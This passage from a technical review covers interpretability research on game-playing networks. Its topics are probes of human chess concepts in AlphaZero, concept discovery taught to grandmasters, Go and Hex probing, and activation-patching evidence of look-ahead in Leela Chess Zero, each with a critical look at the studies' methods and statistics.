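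### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve, and its training site lists a 40-block network released in April 2026 as its strongest reliably rated one. The project also released transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, an analysis service, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no figures. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost encircled groups, so the new architecture alone is not enough reason to expect that weakness to disappear.

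In ordinary positions, a recent raw network often chooses the same move as a search. Razlighi and colleagues took 2,000 positions from the middle of strong amateurs' games, leaving out those where the result was already clear. KataGo's policy chose the same move as a 400-visit search in 74.0% of them, while the human players had chosen it in 39.5%. The remaining 26% needn't all be mistakes, because Go positions often have several moves of nearly equal value. The researchers didn't test ladders or encircled groups separately.

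In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the strongest human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he had a two-stone head start and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the deciding game was a contest over territory without fierce fighting in the middle, so there is no sign that Shin used either of these weaknesses in it.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes and the attacks on KataGo as examples of errors by superhuman programs, but it relies on the earlier experiments. Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo directly, but only up to the May 2024 network. The newer networks' ratings are no substitute for direct tests, because they come only from games against other KataGo networks, and an opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to expose it.

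## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations

The evidence described so far comes from networks' moves and evaluations, but McGrath and colleagues studied the activations inside AlphaZero's chess network. They tested whether simple probes could detect human chess concepts, such as material and king safety, even though the network was trained without human games. They posted the study in 2021 and published a revised version in PNAS in 2022. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a coauthor.

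A few of these concepts, such as a threatened checkmate, involve a move that neither player has made yet. They are the most relevant to look-ahead, and McGrath and colleagues took them as evidence of it.

### The concepts and the probes

In this study, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. One concept returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. That function adds up scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. Many of the 93 are the same score computed for a different side or phase of the game. The team wrote another 116 concepts, covering forks, pins, open files and pawn structure.

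The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. Each probe for a continuous score had 100,000 training positions and 30,000 test positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions so that guessing would be right half the time. Some concepts are rare, so this balancing reduced the smallest training set to about 50,000 positions.

A probe reads the 16,384 activations $\mathbf{z}$ that leave one of the network's 20 blocks and computes a weighted sum, $g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b$. (For yes-or-no concepts, a further function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.) Training minimises

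$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $c_n$ is the concept's true value in position $n$. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. The probe must then rely on a small part of the activations, which leaves it little room to work out the concept by itself.

The score for a continuous concept is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (c_n - g(\mathbf{z}_n))^2}{\sum_n (c_n - \bar{c})^2}$$

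where $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score rescales accuracy so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. A score of 0.75 then means 87.5% correct answers.

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept in each block, and repeated this for many versions of the network saved over a million training steps. They plotted each concept's scores on a grid of blocks against training steps. They call these grids "what-when-where plots" because each shows what the network learned, when in training, and in which block.

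### What the plots contain

Before about 16,000 training steps, probes can barely predict Stockfish's total score. By 64,000 steps, their $r^2$ exceeds 0.75 after ten blocks. Many other concepts become readable at around 32,000 steps. In a trained network, probe accuracy typically rises over roughly the first ten blocks and then levels off. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either select moves or compute something not on their list of concepts.

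| Concept | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Piece count, one side | Pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9 | Readable from the input and every block, even before training |
| Piece count, difference | One side's count minus the other's | Readable only after training, and better in later blocks |
| Stockfish's imbalance score | How well each side's types of piece combine | Peaks in an early block, then drops |
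| Stockfish's threats score | Points for undefended pieces, safe pawn attacks and the like | Fairly low, peaks in an early block, then drops |
| Queen capture | Can the player to move take the enemy queen? | High |
| Mate threat | Could the opponent mate in one if the player to move passed? | High, and rises throughout the network |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | Number of own pawns on squares of that colour | Low even at its peak |

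A drop in probe accuracy in later blocks could mean that the network has used the information and discarded it, or that it now encodes the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess transformer. Their probes detected strategic ideas such as knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deep ones. They conclude that the deep layers drift towards "alien" representations. The two explanations suggested for AlphaZero are more modest and would account for this result equally well.

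Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, where accuracy for knight outposts fell to 72.4%, from 83.6% in standard chess. They attribute the drop to memorised patterns in the network. But the probes were also trained on standard positions, so they may have caused the drop themselves. The Chess960 set also has only 40 positions for each concept.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted the value head's output from human concepts, to find out which ones matter to AlphaZero's evaluation. When they used only piece counts, the fitted piece values settled near the traditional ones after 128,000 training steps. When they used six Stockfish scores together, material and space had a detectable weight by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had no detectable weight until after 8,000 steps, and their weights became substantial only from 32,000, about when probes begin to recover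 these concepts well. Imbalance ended up with almost no weight even though probes can recover it from the early blocks, so a concept can be present in a network's activations and have little to do with its evaluation.

### What a threatened mate says about look-ahead

Calculating whether there is a mate threat takes one move of look-ahead. You give the opponent the turn and check whether any of their moves is checkmate. Because probes detect this concept well, and better in later blocks, the 2021 version of the study concludes that the network implements at least one move of look-ahead. The PNAS version more cautiously says that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded".

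The other evidence comes from the probe's mistakes. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could recapture Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. White has lost a queen and Black still has one, so a plain count puts White nine points behind, although the next move restores the balance. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore this because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway and use the network to evaluate the position, so the network has to account for the recapture. This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint the team examined, so they did not pick it for its striking errors.

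Both findings are good evidence that the activations reflect what a player could do next. But a network can encode a threat without representing the move that carries it out. Suppose Black's king is on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has a rook on e1, the e-file is open, and Black has no piece that can guard e8 or block on f8. White threatens mate by moving the rook to e8. A network could detect this threat from the boxed-in king, the open file and the unguarded back rank, without representing a rook on e8. The probe's output would be positive either way, because its label doesn't include the mating piece or the square. Similarly, a network could detect the queen exchange just by registering that a white piece attacks the queen.

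Mate threats also tend to occur with exposed kings, nearby enemy queens and large material advantages, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting those instead. Balancing the numbers of positions with and without a threat doesn't remove these correlations. A probe that receives only these simpler features would be a useful further control, to see how much the activations add.

Even if the network does calculate these threats, the calculation is only one ply deep. The knight sacrifice on g6 requires representing the rook's arrival on h4 two plies later. For this reason, subsequent work on Leela probed directly for future moves.

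### Opening moves and Kramnik's assessment

AlphaZero's opening play changed abruptly around the time many concepts became readable. At first, the policy gave White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. After 25,000 steps, it began to favour the standard openings, and it fully adopted moving the king's pawn to e4 within 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. The combined probability of Black's four most popular replies to that move rose from 20% to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

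Material and mobility had begun to influence the value head shortly before. McGrath and colleagues therefore suggest that the network could recognise good openings once it had the right concepts. The timing fits this, but a network that is learning quickly improves in many ways at once, and nobody tested whether learning the concepts caused it to recognise good openings.

AlphaZero's preferred openings vary more between training runs than its concepts do. The concept plots from a second run looked much the same as those from the first. But across four runs, the preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, differed. Two runs gave a probability of 89% and 93% to a knight move that starts the Berlin defence, and the other two gave 86% and 89% to a pawn move. Experts consider the two replies about equally good.

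Kramnik compared versions of AlphaZero from different points in training by studying games between them, before he saw any of the other results. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which Kramnik thought understood material only crudely. The version from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik saw king safety as the main difference, since the weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. The version from 128,000 steps beat the one from 64,000 by 52 wins to 8 and was better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

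Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To check this, the team had the versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next 64,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123. The differences are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

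The players in this test also had about a second per move to search. The proposed explanation is that early in training, the nearly uniform policy spreads this search over too many moves to reach the depth that positional play needs. The test therefore measures how the policy helps the engine, and can't establish whether the raw network looks ahead.

### Factors found without labels

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has defined. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations into recurring parts without labels. For each block, it finds 36 patterns and approximates the 256 activations on every square as a sum of these patterns with non-negative weights. Colouring each square by the weight of one pattern shows where on the board that pattern is strong.

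Some of the maps are easy to interpret. One set marks the squares that the player's diagonally moving pieces can reach, and another does the same for the opponent's. In the first block, these maps include only moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appear in later blocks, because a convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares. A map from the third block seems to count the enemy pieces that can move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another appears to mark good moves for the player, including the capture of an undefended queen.

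These maps are closer to representations of moves than a yes-or-no label is, because they include destination squares. But they cover moves available on the current board. A network needs this information to choose a legal move, and could have it without representing the position after any of those moves. The interpretations come from looking at a random sample of positions, and need quantitative tests, according to McGrath and colleagues. Most of the 720 factors in the 20 blocks remain unexplained, especially in the later blocks. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) continued the search for concepts without human labels.

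### Controls and what they leave open

A probe's score is meaningful only if the network, and not the probe, has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. McGrath and colleagues used three baselines to check this:

- Probes on the raw input score low for many concepts, so the probe can't compute those concepts from the board alone.
- Probes on a network with random weights also tend to score low. This matters because even a random network turns the input into a much larger set of numbers, which could make a concept easier to read by accident.
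- Probes trained on random labels score zero everywhere, so the probes aren't simply memorising arbitrary answers.

McGrath and colleagues concede that a probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the concept, and that their method can't distinguish the two cases. The baselines don't rule this out, and neither does testing on new positions if the correlation holds there too. The researchers also see no score between 0 and 1 above which a concept definitely counts as present.

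A low probe score doesn't prove that AlphaZero lacks a concept either. For example, one group of activations might be active on the square of any queen that the player can capture. The penalty on weights may lead the probe to use only the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest. Stockfish's threats score also combines the threats themselves with a judgement of how much each is worth, so a probe could predict it poorly even if AlphaZero represents every threat but values them differently.

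The natural remedy is to change a concept and see whether the output changes. McGrath and colleagues explain that this is hard to do on the board because changing one concept can change another. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. An experimenter can alter the activations instead, but this may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play. Their study did not include such an experiment.

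DeepMind didn't release the network, so other researchers couldn't repeat the study directly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, used 12 checkpoints of an older Leela Chess Zero network with nearly the same architecture. They tested eight concepts, including mate threats, along with a set of random labels. Their plots closely resembled AlphaZero's. Their earlier *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) applied the same kind of probe to smaller boards. The positions came from self-play because no database of human games exists for those variants.

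*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a network not using information that probes can read from its activations. The paper studied Maia-2, which predicts the move a human of a given rating would play, on over a million positions where its prediction changes from a blunder to the best move as the rating goes up. In these positions, Maia-2 picks the best move 14.4% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time for ratings from 1800 to 1999. But probes for 172 concepts were right about 96% of the time at every rating.

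Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 82.8% on new positions. The activations therefore already contained the information needed to find the better moves, even when the network was predicting blunders.

### Go terms in two policy networks

Many of the ideas Go players use have no exact definition. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, therefore used comments that volunteers had written on 9,524 games. They recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in each of 458,182 comments, then trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position mentioned each term. They also defined four patterns by rule: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls.

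Probes were tested on the policy network of ELF OpenGo and on a much weaker network trained to imitate human games. Each result is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment mentions the term than to one whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Atari" scored 0.73 in ELF OpenGo and 0.69 in the other network. The average over all terms was 0.70 in ELF OpenGo and 0.68 in the other network, much lower than the 0.98 and 0.96 for the four patterns. Comments are noisy labels, since reviewers often don't mention what both players can already see.

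Tomlin and colleagues used 60 ordinary words and an untrained copy of the imitation network as controls. Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained network than from the untrained one. But the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.89 in ELF OpenGo, higher than nearly every Go term. Presumably the word tends to appear in comments on particular situations, so its score is another example of the problem of correlates.

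Ladders were by far the hardest of the four patterns to read from both networks. Tomlin and colleagues connect this to Go programs' trouble with ladders. However, apart from trivial cases at the edge, their rule marks any move that extends a chain in atari so that it has exactly two liberties, whether or not the chain will escape. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the network detects the start of a chase, which it could do without any information about a ladder breaker on the far side of the board.

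### When concepts become readable in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) compared probes with play in AlphaZero-style programs for Hex on a 9×9 board. They tested nine concepts, each a small arrangement of stones that human players learn. In a bridge, for example, two stones of one colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other and connects the stones. A player who knows the bridge can rely on the connection without working out those two plies each time, and a network that encodes bridges could do the same.

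The control for the probes scrambles the cells of every board in the same way. The scrambled boards contain the same information but no longer mean anything in Hex. The measure is how much better a probe does on the real boards than on the scrambled ones. By this measure, the network encoded most of the concepts well by the end of training.

To test whether the program uses a concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards for each one. In the bridge test, the opponent plays in one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it plays in the other. The program began to improve on these tests about halfway through training. The search found the right replies before the policy head did, and test results began to improve before probe results. Lovering and colleagues conclude, as one would expect from the training method, that the search discovers the concepts and the network learns them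 as it is trained to match the search.

The exact order is less certain than it sounds because the first gain is defined as a 5% rise over the starting level, which may not mean the same thing for winning forced positions as for probe accuracy. In all the tests, the right move stops an opponent who is about to win, so a program could learn to do that in general without using each concept separately.

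A concept's position on the board affected where in the network probes detected it best. For a bridge, this was the final layers if it was already connected to the player's edges, so that completing it would win, and the middle layers if it stood alone. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a connection to the edges takes more layers to detect, or that concepts which decide the next move are encoded closer to the output. Their probes can't distinguish between these explanations, and they didn't test whether failing to encode a concept on a particular board leads the network to make a mistake there.

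## New concepts extracted from AlphaZero's search lines

The probes in the previous section were applied to one position at a time, and nearly all of them tested for concepts that people had already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's chess network that people may not have. They compared positions along the line its search chose with positions along lines it rejected, then tried to teach the concepts they found to four of the world's best players.

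### Contrasting a better line with a worse one

A concept here is a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with one weight for each activation in a layer. As in a linear probe, the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. Schut and colleagues get their labels from AlphaZero's search instead of having somebody label the training positions, as a probe requires.

AlphaZero runs MCTS from a starting position and chooses a line of play. The researchers pair this line with a worse one from the same search tree, meaning one with a lower value or fewer visits. In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the lines are 5 or 10 plies long and must differ by at least 0.20 in value, 10% in visits, or both. If the gap is smaller, the search may have chosen between them more or less arbitrarily.

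The network then evaluates every position in both lines. Write $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ for its activations after $t$ plies of the chosen line and $\mathbf{z}^-_t$ for its activations after $t$ plies of the worse one. The concept vector is the solution of

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^+_t \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^-_t \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

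where $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and $T$ is the length of the lines. As in McGrath and colleagues' probes, keeping this sum small leaves most weights at zero. Schut and colleagues call such a concept "dynamic" because the inequality has to hold all along the line. (Read literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint, so a working version has to demand some margin.)

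Suppose a toy case has three activations, two plies and a margin of 1, and the chosen line's activations minus the worse line's are (1, 2, −1) after the first ply and (−1, 2, 3) after the second. The first activation is higher in the chosen line after the first ply but lower after the second, and the third is the reverse. The second activation is higher by 2 after both plies, so the solution gives it a weight of 0.5 and the other two weights of 0.

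The inequality as written describes a plan that brings something about, such as more active pieces, while reversing it describes a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece. If a concept matters only to the player carrying out the plan, the constraints apply to every second ply. Schut and colleagues also narrow down the vectors that fit by adding worse lines that branch off later from the chosen one.

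Even so, finding such a vector proves very little. One of the layers used has 16,384 activations, while one starting position supplies perhaps a few dozen constraints. With that many weights to adjust, some vector will separate almost any two lines, including two picked at random. The vector is only interesting if it also works in other positions.

Sparse vectors can also detect familiar ideas, such as the six strategic concepts that Lomasov and colleagues tested in DeepMind's chess transformer. In standard chess, the vectors detected all six more accurately than logistic regression did.

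### Choosing positions and layers

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, Schut and colleagues compared two versions 75 Elo points apart and kept positions where the two policies ranked different moves highest. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* reports 3,974 such positions from 1,308 games.

Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in two of the network's layers, which they chose by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They put positions from each set through the network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy head, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games. The raw inputs had nearly equal ranks,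 728 and 730, so the difference doesn't seem to come from AlphaZero's boards being more varied.

### Teachability and novelty

The first filter tests whether another network can learn from a concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues search for other positions where its inequalities hold between the chosen line and a worse one. They call these positions prototypes and split them at random into a training set and a test set. The student is the latest AlphaZero checkpoint whose policy agrees with the final network's top move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. After training the student on the final network's move probabilities for the training prototypes, the researchers measure how often the two networks agree on the test prototypes.

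As a control, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned much faster from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of them, the student agreed with the final network on the test prototypes as often as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

In the control, students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions, even when both were tested on random positions. Some of what the prototype students learned was therefore general chess skill, which makes it less clear that each vector isolates one idea. The students also had plenty left to learn, since the one in the published training curves had only 16,000 steps of training.

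The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of data, on the activations from AlphaZero's games and on those from human games. They then try to rebuild each concept vector from the first $k$ directions of each set:

$$\text{novelty}_k = \text{error}_k(\text{human games}) - \text{error}_k(\text{AlphaZero's games})$$

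A vector passes the second filter if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error for every $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that remained after the first. Out of 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A vector that passes the novelty filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. The filter depends on which positions occur in games, so a vector may pass even if grandmasters know the idea well but rarely get the chance to play it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, and that a new chess idea will nearly always resemble old ones once somebody describes it in words.

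### One concept and two of its puzzles

In one puzzle, White's natural move is to develop a bishop to e3, and a grandmaster chose it. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 anyway. The only difference is Black's extra pawn move, which weakens the king's defences. A few moves later, White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn is on h6, and would be lost without that weakness.

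Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move to d2, which prepares, among other things, a pawn sacrifice on b4, in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what the two puzzles have in common. They tried to find out by fitting a graph that links the new concept to known ones, and the graph connected it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. That description is fairly vague, and a vector can pass both filters without anyone being able to say what it represents.

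In the first puzzle, Black captures the queen nine plies after the bishop goes to g5. This line came from MCTS, which ran up to 10,000 simulations per puzzle according to the preprint. The example therefore shows how deep the search went, but not whether the raw network represents any of those later moves in a single forward pass from the starting position.

### The study with four grandmasters

All four players hold or have held world championship titles. The preprint's acknowledgements list Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player studied three or four concepts, 13 in total, and no two players studied the same concept.

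In phase 1, a player solved four puzzles for each concept. In phase 2, the player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. In phase 3, the player solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. They worked at home and had about two hours for each of phases 1 and 3, and one hour for phase 2. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's reasoning was wrong. Schut and colleagues say each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a total that evidently counts the phase 1 puzzles twice.

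| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published table gives the last two gains as 16% and 6%, but the raw counts give 17 and 9 points.)

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Much of the gain came from the first player. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

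Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant, reporting a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and given this split of rises, zeros and falls, their standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the published standard error would imply.

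The bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The student network had a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions between two rounds of puzzles. A player who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may start looking for strange moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but argue that players at this level are harder to influence because they always search for non-obvious moves. They also point out that some puzzles may have been harder than others, which matters with only four per concept in each phase. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, suggests that the players may have failed early puzzles because they calculated less accurately than AlphaZero, not because they were missing a concept.

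Schut and colleagues say the results "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and call for a larger study. That seems right, but the players' comments at least suggest they found the ideas worth learning. They described moves as "something new" and "not natural", and one called a plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot" even after seeing the solution.

### What follows for look-ahead

The method gives the network the future positions that dynamic concepts involve as input, so these concepts alone don't show that the network plans ahead. The activations $\mathbf{z}^+_5$ come from a forward pass on the position five plies later. AlphaZero's input also includes the seven preceding positions, so the network receives the moves that led there as well.

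Both lines begin from the same board, so their activations at $t = 0$ are identical and the constraint $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_0 \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_0$ holds for any vector $\mathbf{v}$. The starting position, where look-ahead would have to take place, therefore has no effect on which vectors satisfy the constraints.

The vectors therefore show that the network's activations differ between better and worse future positions when it is given those positions as input. Any network with a good value head should have this property, because the value head has to distinguish good positions from bad ones. A network that never represented future moves could still produce such vectors, with the search supplying all the look-ahead.

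Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended the approach to a convolutional Leela network and included the starting position. Each example joins the network's activations for the starting position to those for a later position from a better or worse line. A sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, then separates the features that both lines share from those that differ. As a check, Poupart trained a linear probe to tell better lines from worse ones using these features. On new examples, its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was only 0.58, or about 58% accuracy if the two kinds of line were equally common. Because both lines start from the same position, any difference between them must still come from the later position.

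*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) contrasts good and bad futures without using a network's activations. Press and Golubev had language models write short programs that test a board for some feature, such as a material lead or a dangerous passed pawn. They kept the features that were more common in winning positions and used them to explain why positions after Stockfish's best move were better than positions after a weaker one. They state that their score does not measure whether the explanations "reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". The differences they describe are facts about the boards, and a concept vector could be picking up similar facts.

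The teachability test is closer to a test of learned look-ahead, because the student gets only the starting position and has to choose the first move of a plan in one forward pass. It learned to do this for new positions without training on the rest of the line. But the prototypes for a concept may look alike from the start, with similar pawn structures or a similarly placed king, and the student could have learned to recognise those similarities.

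## Causal tests for future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues gave Leela's T82 transformer only the current position of a tactical puzzle. They tested whether the network represents the third move of the winning line while computing the first, and whether its output depends on that representation. The second test required altering the network's activations, which McGrath and colleagues had not done in their study of AlphaZero.

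Jenner and colleagues looked for information about a future move on that move's own source and target squares. In the knight puzzle, the rook moves from d4 to h4 on the 3rd move, so those are the squares to examine, along with g6, where the knight lands.

### Puzzles that a much smaller network fails

The experiments needed positions that are hard to solve at a glance. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three plies. They then applied three filters:

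- Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with only 390,000 parameters, had to give 10% or less to every move the player makes in the line.
- T82 had to give at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- Little Demon 2 had to give at least 50% to the opponent's first reply.

The second filter is there because the experiments test for one particular line. When T82 fails a puzzle, it may be following a wrong line, but there are many of those and the researchers wouldn't know which to look for. The third filter keeps only puzzles where the opponent's reply is predictable. If the opponent had two good replies that called for different answers, there would be no single 3rd move to look for.

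About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, passed. Lichess's puzzle ratings reflect what people find hard, which may differ from what networks find hard, so they were not used to measure difficulty.

Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not tune them on their experimental results, but they began filtering only after seeing their first results. Jenner writes in a post about the paper that those results, on ordinary tactical puzzles, were noisy and often small, and that they became cleaner once the team discarded puzzles the weak network could solve. This is a sensible way to find a mechanism if one exists, but it also means that the effect sizes below come from positions where the team already had reason to expect large effects.

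### Choosing the altered boards

Activation patching needs a second board to supply the replacement activations. If that board differs from the puzzle in many ways, nearly every part of the network will have different activations, and the experiment won't single out any particular part. Jenner and colleagues had this problem when they used other puzzles from their dataset as the second board. They got much clearer results by making small changes to the puzzle by hand that spoiled the best move for a reason that wasn't obvious, and then automated the procedure.

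For each puzzle, a program generates a few hundred candidates. Each candidate adds one pawn, removes one pawn, or moves one piece other than a pawn to an empty square. After discarding illegal positions, the program keeps a candidate only if it meets three conditions:

- T82's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
- Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. (A move at 8%, for example, can fall only to about 6.6%.)
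- The change doesn't make the position much better for the player. T82's estimate of winning minus losing can rise by at most 0.1.

The second condition removes obvious changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the first move lands. The third removes boards where the original move is no longer best only because a better one has become available, such as taking a free queen. From the remaining candidates, the program picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

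In the knight puzzle, a pawn on h6 prevents the rook's mate but doesn't stop the knight from reaching g6 or giving check. A network that evaluated the knight move only by its immediate effects would probably not rate it much lower because of the pawn.

These conditions favour changes that matter because of what happens later in the line. The patching experiment measures where in the network the difference matters, which the conditions do not determine.

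### Patching one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues patched every square in every layer, one at a time.

Replacing the vector on the altered square did the most damage in the early layers, while replacing the vector on the first move's target square did the most in the late layers. Both results follow from how the network is built, since the two boards initially differ only at the altered square and the policy head reads the first move's target square at the end. Surprisingly, the vector on the 3rd move's target square became unusually important in the middle layers. In the knight puzzle, the largest effect moves from h6 in the early layers to h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers.

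Square h4 is the same on both boards, so its vector starts out identical in the two runs. Any later difference must have reached h4 through attention. When replacing the h4 vector makes the knight move less likely, the network must have been using information at h4 that depends on whether h6 is free.

In layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues also found the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two target squares. These maximum effects averaged 0.55. This is a demanding comparison because the competing square is chosen separately for each puzzle, after the effects are known.

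What such a fall means for the network's choice depends on how confident it was to begin with:

| Fall in log odds | Correct move starts at 50% | Correct move starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% |

A network that was 90% sure of the right move would therefore still play it after an average-sized fall. The experiment measures how much the network relies on a square, not how often the network changes its move.

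Replacing all 64 vectors is equivalent to running the network on the altered board. In every puzzle, the network gives the correct move a probability of at least 50% on the original board and below 10% on the altered one, so the move's log odds fall by at least 2.2, and often by much more. By comparison, an average fall of 1.88 from replacing the vector at a single square is large.

The effects vary widely between puzzles, which the average doesn't show. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, podcast host Filan asked how big the effects should be before readers accept the explanation. Jenner replied that they tend to be large where they appear, often lowering a move's probability from 50% or 60% to 10% or less, but that some puzzles show no effect even after filtering. The team looked at some of those by hand and could usually explain them away, though Jenner conceded that this maybe shouldn't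 convince readers.

### A head that carries information from the 3rd move to the first

Information on h4 can influence the choice of the knight move only if it reaches g6 before the policy head reads that square. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in head L12H12's attention table was the one that moves information from the 3rd move's target square to the first move's target square. By chance, any given entry would be the largest in about 0.02% of puzzles. The head's layer also fits the patching results, in which the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target square matters most after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving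 information "backward in time", since it goes from a later move to an earlier one.

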